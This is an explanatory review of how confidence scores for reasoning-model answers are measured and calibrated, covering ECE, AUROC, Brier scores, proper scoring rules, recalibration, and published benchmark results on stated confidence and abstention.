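# Estimating whether a reasoning model's answer is correct: trained verifiers that read the reasoning, and untrained confidence judges

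## What does it mean for a confidence score to be calibrated?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it gives an answer. Developers train this behaviour into the model, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its attempts at a problem succeed. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, both from January 2025, are early examples. The working that a user can see is called the reasoning trace, or trace. The answer that follows may be a number, a program, or a choice among options. An answer that is itself a judgement, such as "this statement is false" or "this proof fails", is called a verdict.

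Such models are useful but make enough mistakes that their answers need checking. On a benchmark, answers can be checked against an answer key. In ordinary use there is no key, so a programmer or an automated pipeline that receives an answer has only the question, the answer and perhaps the trace to judge it by. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that is meant to be the probability that this particular answer is correct. When the answer is a verdict, the score is the probability assigned to that verdict. For example, a model that declares a proof invalid with confidence 0.9 assigns a probability of 0.9 to the proof being invalid.

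Researchers produce such scores in two broad ways. Some train an estimator on past answers labeled right or wrong, and others ask an existing language model for a score. To compare these methods, we need to know what makes a score good, and a score can be good in two separate respects.

### Levels and ranking

Calibration concerns the level of the scores. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 each, about 80 should be right. In symbols, perfect calibration means

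P(answer correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" is the standard warning that a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. On an image-recognition test, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident.

Nobody can check the equation directly, because a score can take any value in the range and a test set holds only so many answers. The usual way out is to sort the answers into M bins by score and to compare, within each bin, the average score with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

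ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average score in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total number of answers. The best possible ECE is zero. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are drawn. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Errors can also cancel inside a bin when some answers have scores that are too high and others have scores that are too low. The maximum calibration error is a stricter measure that uses the worst bin instead of the average. It is unstable because the worst bin may hold very few answers. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* and found that the worst bin generally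 held only one answer or a few.

Discrimination concerns the order of the scores. Do right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the absolute numbers? The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The name comes from a plot, but the quantity has a plain reading, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, spell out: it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. To compute it, pair every right answer with every wrong answer and count:

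AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Halve every score and the AUROC does not move, since the order is the same.

The Brier score is sensitive to level and order at once. It is the mean squared difference between the score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

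Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. An estimator that gives 0.5 to everything always gets 0.25.

### One hundred answers, seventy of them right

Suppose a reasoning model has answered 100 questions and got 70 right. Judge A gives every answer a score of 0.9. All the answers fall in one bin, with average score 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, so the ECE is 0.20. Every right answer ties with every wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as if the judge had given every answer a score of 0.5.

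Suppose we correct Judge A's overconfidence by lowering every score to 0.7. Its ECE falls to zero, so it is perfectly calibrated on these questions, and its Brier score improves to 0.21. But it still can't identify errors, because it gives correct and incorrect answers the same score.

Verifier B gives 0.9 to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Each group's accuracy equals its score (54/60 = 0.9 and 16/40 = 0.4), so the ECE is again zero. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, and 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708 are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. The Brier score is 0.15.

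| Estimator | Scores given | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 to all | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Judge A, recalibrated | 0.7 to all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Verifier B | 0.9 to 60, 0.4 to 40 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

The recalibrated Judge A and Verifier B have the same ECE, but Verifier B is more useful for deciding which answers to check by hand. Its low-scoring group of 40 answers contains 24 of the 30 errors, whereas Judge A's scores give no reason to check one answer before another.

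The Brier score separates the two because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a decomposition that meteorologists use, in which the expected score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the questions, so it is the same for every judge and verifier, in this case 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The original Judge A has miscalibration of 0.04 (the square of 0.9 − 0.7) and no discrimination, so its expected score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. Verifier B has no miscalibration and discrimination of 0.06 (the average squared distance of its two levels from the overall rate of 0.7), so its expected score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

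Because of the uncertainty term, an estimator with no skill can get a very good Brier score when nearly all answers are wrong, by assigning very low confidence to every answer. Kadavath and colleagues encountered this problem with small models on a programming test, where almost every attempt failed. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between estimators that scored the same set of answers.

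Judge A resembles a real judge tested in *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, whether its own answers to a broad multiple-choice exam were correct, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. This score had an ECE of 0.200 and an AUROC of 0.584. A much smaller model that they had trained on labelled answers reached an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.849.

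ECE also misleads when the answerer is very good. The original Judge A, with its fixed confidence of 0.9, has an ECE of zero on an easier set where 90 of 100 answers are right, but 0.50 on a hard set where 40 are right. Mei and colleagues found that real models also had lower ECE when benchmark accuracy was higher, as one would expect if the models attached high confidence to nearly everything. Good calibration on a benchmark that a model has almost mastered is therefore weak evidence that its confidence is informative. Calibration always depends on the population of questions as well as the estimator.

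### Why some losses reward the true probability

Both trained verifiers and untrained judges need to be evaluated with a proper scoring rule, under which an estimator cannot improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. The loss function used to train a verifier needs the same property. A rule is strictly proper if an estimator can get the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually holds. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a proper scoring rule, when he wrote about weather forecasts in 1950.

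Let p be the true probability that an answer is right and q the reported score. For the Brier score and for cross-entropy (also known as log loss, the usual loss in training classifiers) the proof takes a line each:

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the judge gives it confidence q, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at q = p.

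For cross-entropy, the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q < p and positive when q > p, so the minimum is again at q = p.

Fewer losses reward honest reports than one might expect. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the absolute difference |y − q| as a counterexample. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30. An estimator trained on this loss learns to report probabilities that are too extreme. ECE has the opposite defect as a training target, because an estimator can bring it to zero by reporting the overall success rate for every answer.

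The "true probability" that a proper loss rewards is the probability that the answer is right given the information available to the estimator. An answer that already exists is either right or wrong, so an estimator with complete information would give only ones and zeros. For an estimator with no input, 0.7 is the correct report in the example above. One that reads the question can do better, and one that also reads the trace may do better still. *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines confidence as the probability of a correct answer given a piece of text, which can be the question alone, the question with part of a response, or the question with the whole response.

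Training with a proper loss does not guarantee calibrated scores in practice, because the proofs concern averages over the whole population and training uses a finite sample. Guo and colleagues observed that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence, which makes it overconfident on new cases. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper losses can also rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For a score of 0.99 on a wrong answer, the Brier penalty is just under 1, while the cross-entropy penalty is about 4.6 and has no upper limit as the score approaches 1. Users for whom confident errors are disastrous therefore have some reason to prefer cross-entropy.

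### Repairing the levels afterwards

Recalibration can correct scores that are too high overall. It takes a batch of answers with known labels, fits a curve from the old scores to the observed frequency of correct answers, and applies the curve to all later scores. Guo and colleagues describe the two classic methods.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. If z is the estimator's raw output before it becomes a probability, the new score is

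q = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)),

and one chooses a and b to minimise cross-entropy on the labelled batch, leaving the estimator itself alone. Temperature scaling is a version with a single parameter, which divides all the raw outputs by the same number. It was enough for Kadavath and colleagues, whose models looked badly miscalibrated after training on human feedback: dividing by 2.5 largely repaired this on three different tests.

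Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps to minimise squared error. It otherwise assumes no particular shape, so it is more flexible than Platt scaling but generally needs more labelled data.

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can create a ranking. Platt scaling with a positive a keeps all answers in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression changes the AUROC only by merging neighbouring scores into ties. Judge A gives every answer a score of 0.9, so any recalibration curve would give them all the same new score. Xiao and colleagues trained a verifier on exam questions and applied it to trivia questions, where its ECE was 0.105. After they fitted a smooth recalibration curve on 5% of the trivia data, the ECE dropped to 0.031 and the AUROC stayed at 0.896.

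So wrong levels are usually easy to correct but a poor ranking is not, which is a reason to look at AUROC first when comparing estimators. The correction depends on later questions resembling the labelled batch. If the subject or difficulty shifts, or if there are no labels at all, the user has to rely on the raw levels, and it matters a good deal whether those were reasonably calibrated.

### Where the scores come from

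The simplest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model for an answer and a number between 0 and 100 for how likely that answer is to be correct. Mei and colleagues used this method, called stated confidence, because it needs only a text interface, and the developers of closed reasoning models generally did not let outsiders see token probabilities.

When the model's token probabilities are available, one can use P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced. The prompt asks whether a proposed answer to a question is (A) True or (B) False, and the score is the probability the model gives to "True" as its next output. Xiao and colleagues use a variant with "yes" and "no". In the original experiments, which predate reasoning models, P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, and scores were mostly near 0.5. Adding examples with known labels improved calibration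 more than it improved AUROC. The larger models still separated right answers from wrong ones with some success. The prompt may include or omit the reasoning trace, and results for one version may not hold for the other.

Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the question many times and measure how often the answers agree. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write up to 40 solutions to each problem, with some randomness in the choice of words, and then took a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. They meant the method to raise accuracy, but they also found that the share of solutions agreeing with the winning answer correlated closely with accuracy on school mathematics problems, so the share can serve as a confidence score. If 32 of 40 solutions end in 18, the answer 18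 gets a score of 0.8, though the procedure doesn't ensure that answers with that score are right 80% of the time.

Counting votes works when the answers are numbers or option letters. With free text, two answers can differ in wording and agree in substance. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by semantic entropy, which has three steps. Sample several answers. Group those that mean the same, using a second language model to test whether each of two answers implies the other. Then add up the probabilities within each group c and compute the entropy over groups, a measure of how widely the probability spreads:

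SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94, which looks like serious doubt. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues added a version that estimates each group's probability by its share of the samples, so it works without access to the model's probabilities. Semantic entropy can exceed 1, and high values mean low confidence, so it is not itself a probability of being right. On its own it only ranks answers, and turning it into a confidence score requires a recalibration curve.

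Both sampling methods measure how consistently a model answers, so they can miss errors that it repeats. If the model has learned a common misconception, all 40 solutions may agree on it. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but not systematic ones.

The remaining two sources need answers labelled right or wrong from the start. A trace-reading verifier is a model, often a language model, trained on such answers to estimate correctness from the written response and its reasoning. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the answering model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its text. Farquhar and colleagues used a simple probe for comparison, a logistic regression on the model's final internal state.

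### What "untrained" means

An untrained confidence judge is a language model that is prompted to assess an answer but hasn't been trained on labelled right and wrong answers for that purpose. It has had enormous amounts of other training. It may be a reasoning model that learned mathematics from millions of problems with known answers, and it may be far more capable than the verifier it is compared with. But it has never been trained by putting a probability on an answer and then learning whether the answer was right, whereas a verifier has, and that training changed the verifier's weights. The term applies whether the judge assesses its own answers or another model's.

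Some methods are neither clearly trained nor clearly untrained. P(True) with labelled examples in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged but uses labels, so Farquhar and colleagues class it as supervised "in-context". Adding Platt scaling to a prompted judge means fitting two parameters to labels. If a recalibrated verifier has a lower ECE than a raw judge, it would be unfair to credit the whole gap to the verifier's reading of the trace, since part of it may come from recalibration, which could also have been applied to the judge. AUROC is largely unaffected by this problem.

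Semantic entropy counts as untrained, although it is not a judge, because the helper model that compares meanings was trained on a different task and not on which answers were correct. Semantic entropy's results are also a reason not to assume that methods using correctness labels always do better. Farquhar and colleagues compared methods over 30 combinations of task and model, using only older chat models that gave answers of about a sentence. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) with labelled examples and 0.687 for the probe trained on labels.

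## How far can a reasoning model's own stated confidence be trusted?

Chat models, which answer without extended reasoning, are usually overconfident when asked how sure they are. Reasoning models do better, and their stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But its accuracy varies greatly with the type of question. On trivia, stated confidence can be nearly accurate without adjustment, while on hard expert questions it is often far too high.

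### Reasoning models compared with chat models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with chat models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered six sets of 1,000 questions, two of factual questions and four of multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, the model worked through the problem, considered how confident it was, and picked one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". In 33 of the 36 pairings of a reasoning model with a question set, the reasoning model beat its chat counterpart on every calibration measure, including AUROC.

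Factual questions give the cleanest comparison, because long reasoning hardly changes accuracy on them. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has the same base model but was trained to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1, had an ECE of 0.042 and almost the same accuracy (73% against 72%). Its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.782 against 0.769), so the two models differed mainly in how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Other pairs also differed in how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. On NonambigQA, the second factual set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than the chat model GLM-4, but it had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643) and a lower ECE.

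The chat model Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill used a wider range, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly above 60%. But it rarely stated a confidence below 55%, which is a problem when most of its answers are wrong.

On some subjects, a reasoning model's stated confidence can also be better than a chat model's and still be poor. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam, all six reasoning models had better (lower) Brier scores than their chat counterparts. But their scores ran from 0.275 to 0.385, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

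In all three exceptions to the general pattern, the chat model had the higher AUROC, and Yoon and colleagues traced this to the answer options. When a chat model's calculated answer was among the options, the model tended to state 95% confidence. When the answer was missing, the model chose the nearest option and stated 85%. The missing answer was in effect a hint that the model had made a mistake, and ordinary questions don't include such a hint.

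### Which parts of the reasoning help

Yoon and colleagues credit the improvement to "slow thinking", by which they mean exploring alternatives, checking and backtracking. They cut each reasoning trace off at every tenth of its length and made the model answer at that point. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the trace went on, even though their accuracy on these factual questions stayed fairly stable. The chat models' calibration did not improve consistently.

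They then edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, using GPT-4.1 for most of the rewriting, and had the model state its confidence again after reading the edited version. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Trace given back to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
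| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Deliberately reflecting on confidence mattered little. Thinking about the question itself mattered more, and removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning harmed the calibration of the stated confidence most. This removal had less effect on how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On NonambigQA, it raised the ECE from 0.195 to 0.341 but lowered the AUROC only from 0.749 to 0.728. Removing the hedges improved the ranking. The model then almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and most answers at 95% were right while most at 65% were wrong.

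The edit that removed alternatives kept only the passages supporting the final answer, and any reader who sees only one side of a case tends to be more confident in it. The experiment therefore shows that R1-Distill's confidence responds to doubts written in the trace, but it is weaker evidence about how those doubts arose or whether they were well founded.

A further experiment suggests the benefit doesn't require special training. Chat models imitated R1-Distill's style when their prompts included three of its traces. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

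### Fewer admissions of ignorance

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared two kinds of reasoning training using three models from the same family. The first was a chat model. The second had supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate long reasoning traces written by a stronger model. The third also had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter models on AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short, obscure factual questions).

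| Model | AIME: ECE / AUROC | GPQA Diamond: ECE / AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.752 / 0.695 | 0.411 / 0.603 | 0.623 / 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (imitation) | 0.240 / 0.813 | 0.217 / 0.798 | 0.702 / 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B (with reinforcement learning) | 0.183 / 0.928 | 0.174 / 0.790 | 0.624 / 0.615 |

The gains are large on mathematics and science. Part of the drop in ECE comes from higher accuracy. The chat model solved about 10% of the AIME problems, while R1-Distill solved 66%. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence itself improved.

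There was no gain on SimpleQA, and imitation training made the stated confidence levels worse. It also nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual test, the 32-billion-parameter chat model declined 2,492 questions, while the imitation-trained model declined 76 and Skywork 63. The reasoning models were right on less than 4% of the questions that only they attempted. R1-Distill's ECE on those questions was 0.717, which implies an average stated confidence of around 75%.

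Both research groups tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B against Qwen2.5-32B and got opposite results on factual questions. Difficulty probably explains most of this. R1-Distill got 73% of TriviaQA right but only 7% of SimpleQA, and a model that seldom states confidence below 55% can be well calibrated on TriviaQA but not SimpleQA. Unanswered questions matter too, because Zeng and colleagues calculated calibration only on attempted ones, which favours a model that declines questions it would have got wrong. On questions that all three 32-billion-parameter models attempted, the ECEs were closer together, at 0.591 for the chat model, 0.640 for R1-Distill and 0.600 for Skywork.

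Not all reasoning models lose caution. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, also declined fewer questions than DeepSeek's chat model V3 (81 versus 480), but it was more accurate on SimpleQA and its ECE fell from 0.515 to 0.324. Earlier work discussed by Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 was better calibrated on factual questions than the chat model GPT-4o and declined more of them. The tendency to answer everything therefore seems to come from how some developers trained their models, particularly smaller open ones, rather than from long reasoning itself.

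How a model is asked for its confidence can also change the results. Asking in a second turn, after the answer, lowered Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME from 0.752 to 0.289 but raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Psychologists have long known that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same "hard-easy effect" in eleven models, five of them reasoning models. Across all question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests and underconfident on easier science trivia.

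Difficulty is hard to isolate when questions also differ in subject, so the LifeEval test keeps the subject fixed and varies how close a guess must be. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess. The models were overconfident on the 1-year range, stating 34.2% on average when the actual figure was 9.6%, and underconfident on the 20-year range, stating 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

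Noise alone could make average confidence too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

The effect was much weaker in reasoning models. When the best achievable chance of success fell by 10 points, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in the chat models and less than 2 in the reasoning models. The average correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models, and the average ECEs were 0.037 and 0.150 respectively. The reasoning models' figures are excellent, but LifeEval is an unusually favourable task. A model can estimate the spread of human lifespans from general knowledge and doesn't have to detect errors in its own argument.

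The models also preferred round numbers. In LifeEval, 91.4% of the confidence reports from chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models. The reasoning models differed widely, with 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 99% for Claude Sonnet 4. Rounding to the nearest 5% barely harms calibration. Using only a few values is more serious, because recalibration can't separate answers that share a score. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence clustered on a few values for programming problems, even in models trained to state it better.

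### Frontier models in 2026

The most widely reported calibration figures for frontier models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in expected calibration error (ECE).

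A model that claimed certainty on every answer would have an error of about 100 minus its accuracy. The table compares these errors with that reference point for several models. The figures come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and from copies of the leaderboard in the February and May 2026 versions of the Wikipedia article on the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

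| Model | Date of figure | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | 100 − accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0 | 83 | 92.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20.3 | 34 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6 | 49 | 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4 | 46 | 65.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24.4 | 67 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2 | 47 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 |
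| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |

On August 7, 2025, the best accuracy on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was 25.3%, and all but five models had calibration errors of 70 or more. By late 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' board for the same exam (latest update note September 17) had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, the lowest on the board. Most of the other leading entries had errors between 38 and 57. The board listed Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 with an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration figure.

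Errors have therefore fallen, but probably partly because accuracy has risen. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error of 51 is close to what it would have been if the model had stated 100% confidence every time. GPT-5.4 Pro had similar accuracy but a noticeably lower error.

A low error also doesn't prove that a model's stated confidence tracks whether its answers are right. When o3 appeared in April 2025, its error was 34, far below o1's 83. But when Han, Lee and colleagues replaced o3's stated confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error was 36, not significantly worse. o3's confidence was spread evenly over that range and had little visible relation to whether the answer was right. On easy school mathematics o3 was underconfident, averaging 84% confidence with 97% of answers correct. Asking it to explain its confidence cut its error there from 24 to 9, though it never gave the explanation.

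*Humanity's Last Exam* also over-represents questions that mislead models, because it accepted a question only if several frontier models had failed it (or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance). Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from mistakes in the answer key. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, as the paper's February version notes.

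Some of the same models look far better on a different test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions in July 2026. A quarter of the questions, such as one about the colour of a street kiosk in Madrid on a given day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores among the models, 0.103 each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

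A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models, despite getting fewer answers right (70.5%, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Stating those overall success rates as the confidence for every answer would give Brier scores of about 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. The volunteer's actual score was 0.10 lower than this baseline and Gemini's was 0.04 lower, so the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative about individual answers.

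Gemini 3.1 Pro thus has one of the best results on ConfidenceBench but one of the poorer results among leading models on Humanity's Last Exam. It can evidently state low confidence when a question plainly asks for information it can't have, but its stated confidence is less reliable when it has worked out a seemingly correct answer to a hard question.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

Stated confidence tracks correctness imperfectly, and it may also track the model's readiness to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026) tested this possibility in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first phase of the experiment, the model answers a question and rates its confidence on a ten-level scale, without knowing that a decision will follow. In the second, it sees its answer and trace again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user,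 or abstains and replies "I don't know".

Kumaran ran this on four reasoning models and four benchmarks, giving 16 combinations. In 15 of them, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16.

A second analysis asked how much of the variation in confidence goes with each factor. The measure is partial eta squared:

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_residual)

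SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. SS_factor is the variation in confidence associated with one factor, and SS_residual is the variation left after the analysis accounts for correctness, the decision and their interaction. The median was 0.25 for the decision to commit or abstain, meaning that the decision accounted for a quarter of the variation not associated with correctness or the interaction. For correctness, the median was 0.06. The two fractions have different denominators, so they aren't shares of a single total.

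These results could occur even if confidence measured only the chance of being right, because a score always predicts a decision based on it better than it predicts an uncertain outcome. For example, Verifier B from the previous section was perfectly calibrated and scored every answer either 0.9 or 0.4. If a system withholds every answer scored below 0.5, the score predicts withholding with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.79. The difference of 0.21 is larger than Kumaran's median.

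Kumaran tries to separate the two explanations. In chat models, the probability given to the chosen option predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, so he used it to represent the model's evidence for the answer. He then removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with that probability. What remained still predicted whether the model would answer or abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). This is good evidence that a chat model's stated confidence partly reflects something unrelated to correctness. In Gemma 4, a Google model run without reasoning, shifting the internal activations along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

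The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. Their trace has usually settled on an answer before they write the final option letter, so the letter's token probability no longer reflects their earlier uncertainty. Where that probability was available, it predicted correctness less well than stated confidence did in four of seven combinations. Kumaran also removed the part of confidence associated with whether each answer was right, and the remainder kept a median of 87% of its power to predict the decision. But Verifier B's scores would pass that test too, since whether an answer was right doesn't determine how probable it looked beforehand. A separate "commitment" component in reasoning models is therefore plausible but not established. Their confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones to some degree, and they abstained more often on wrong answers in all 16 combinations.

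### Do models act on their stated confidence?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put a price on errors. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining scores 0. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so answering is worthwhile only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The researchers stated the penalty in the prompt and varied it up to 100. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10, and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

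The models failed to take the penalty for a wrong answer into account when deciding whether to answer. They almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect the probability of an error.

This is compatible with Kumaran's result, because a model may abstain mainly on its least confident answers and still not raise its confidence threshold when errors are penalized more heavily. Kumaran also asked models whether to abstain in a separate step, after they had answered, and the reasoning models he tested abstained on 4% to 46% of questions.

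Wang, Zhou and colleagues then made the decision for the models by applying the threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. After adjustment for the size of the penalty, the score rose from −0.610 to −0.033 for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and from −0.517 to −0.169 for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to use it.

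That is only partly right for these questions, because all ten models still had negative scores, and abstaining every time would have scored zero. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 0.89 and had an expected calibration error of 0.50, which means many of its wrong answers passed even a high threshold. A programmer who filters answers by stated confidence should apply the threshold outside the model and, on questions this hard, recalibrate the confidence values first.

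## Does longer reasoning make stated confidence more accurate?

Letting a model reason for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) before it answers makes its stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning beyond that has smaller and less consistent effects. On questions the model can't answer, the extra reasoning may raise its confidence in a wrong answer. Papers have come to opposite conclusions about longer reasoning, partly because they measured different things.

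### From no reasoning to some

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, set a budget for how long R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned before it answered. If the model stopped early, their program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, the program cut the reasoning off, and the model had to give an answer and its confidence as a percentage. With a budget of zero, it answered immediately. The 270 questions covered school mathematics (99), competition mathematics (26), TriviaQA (66), SimpleQA (40) and exam questions with the answer options removed (39).

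When the model answered without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Allowing 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

On mathematics, this could just mean that the model needs to do the calculation before it can tell whether it has succeeded. The factual questions are more informative because reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy on them. With about 220 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose from 51% to 53%, while the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

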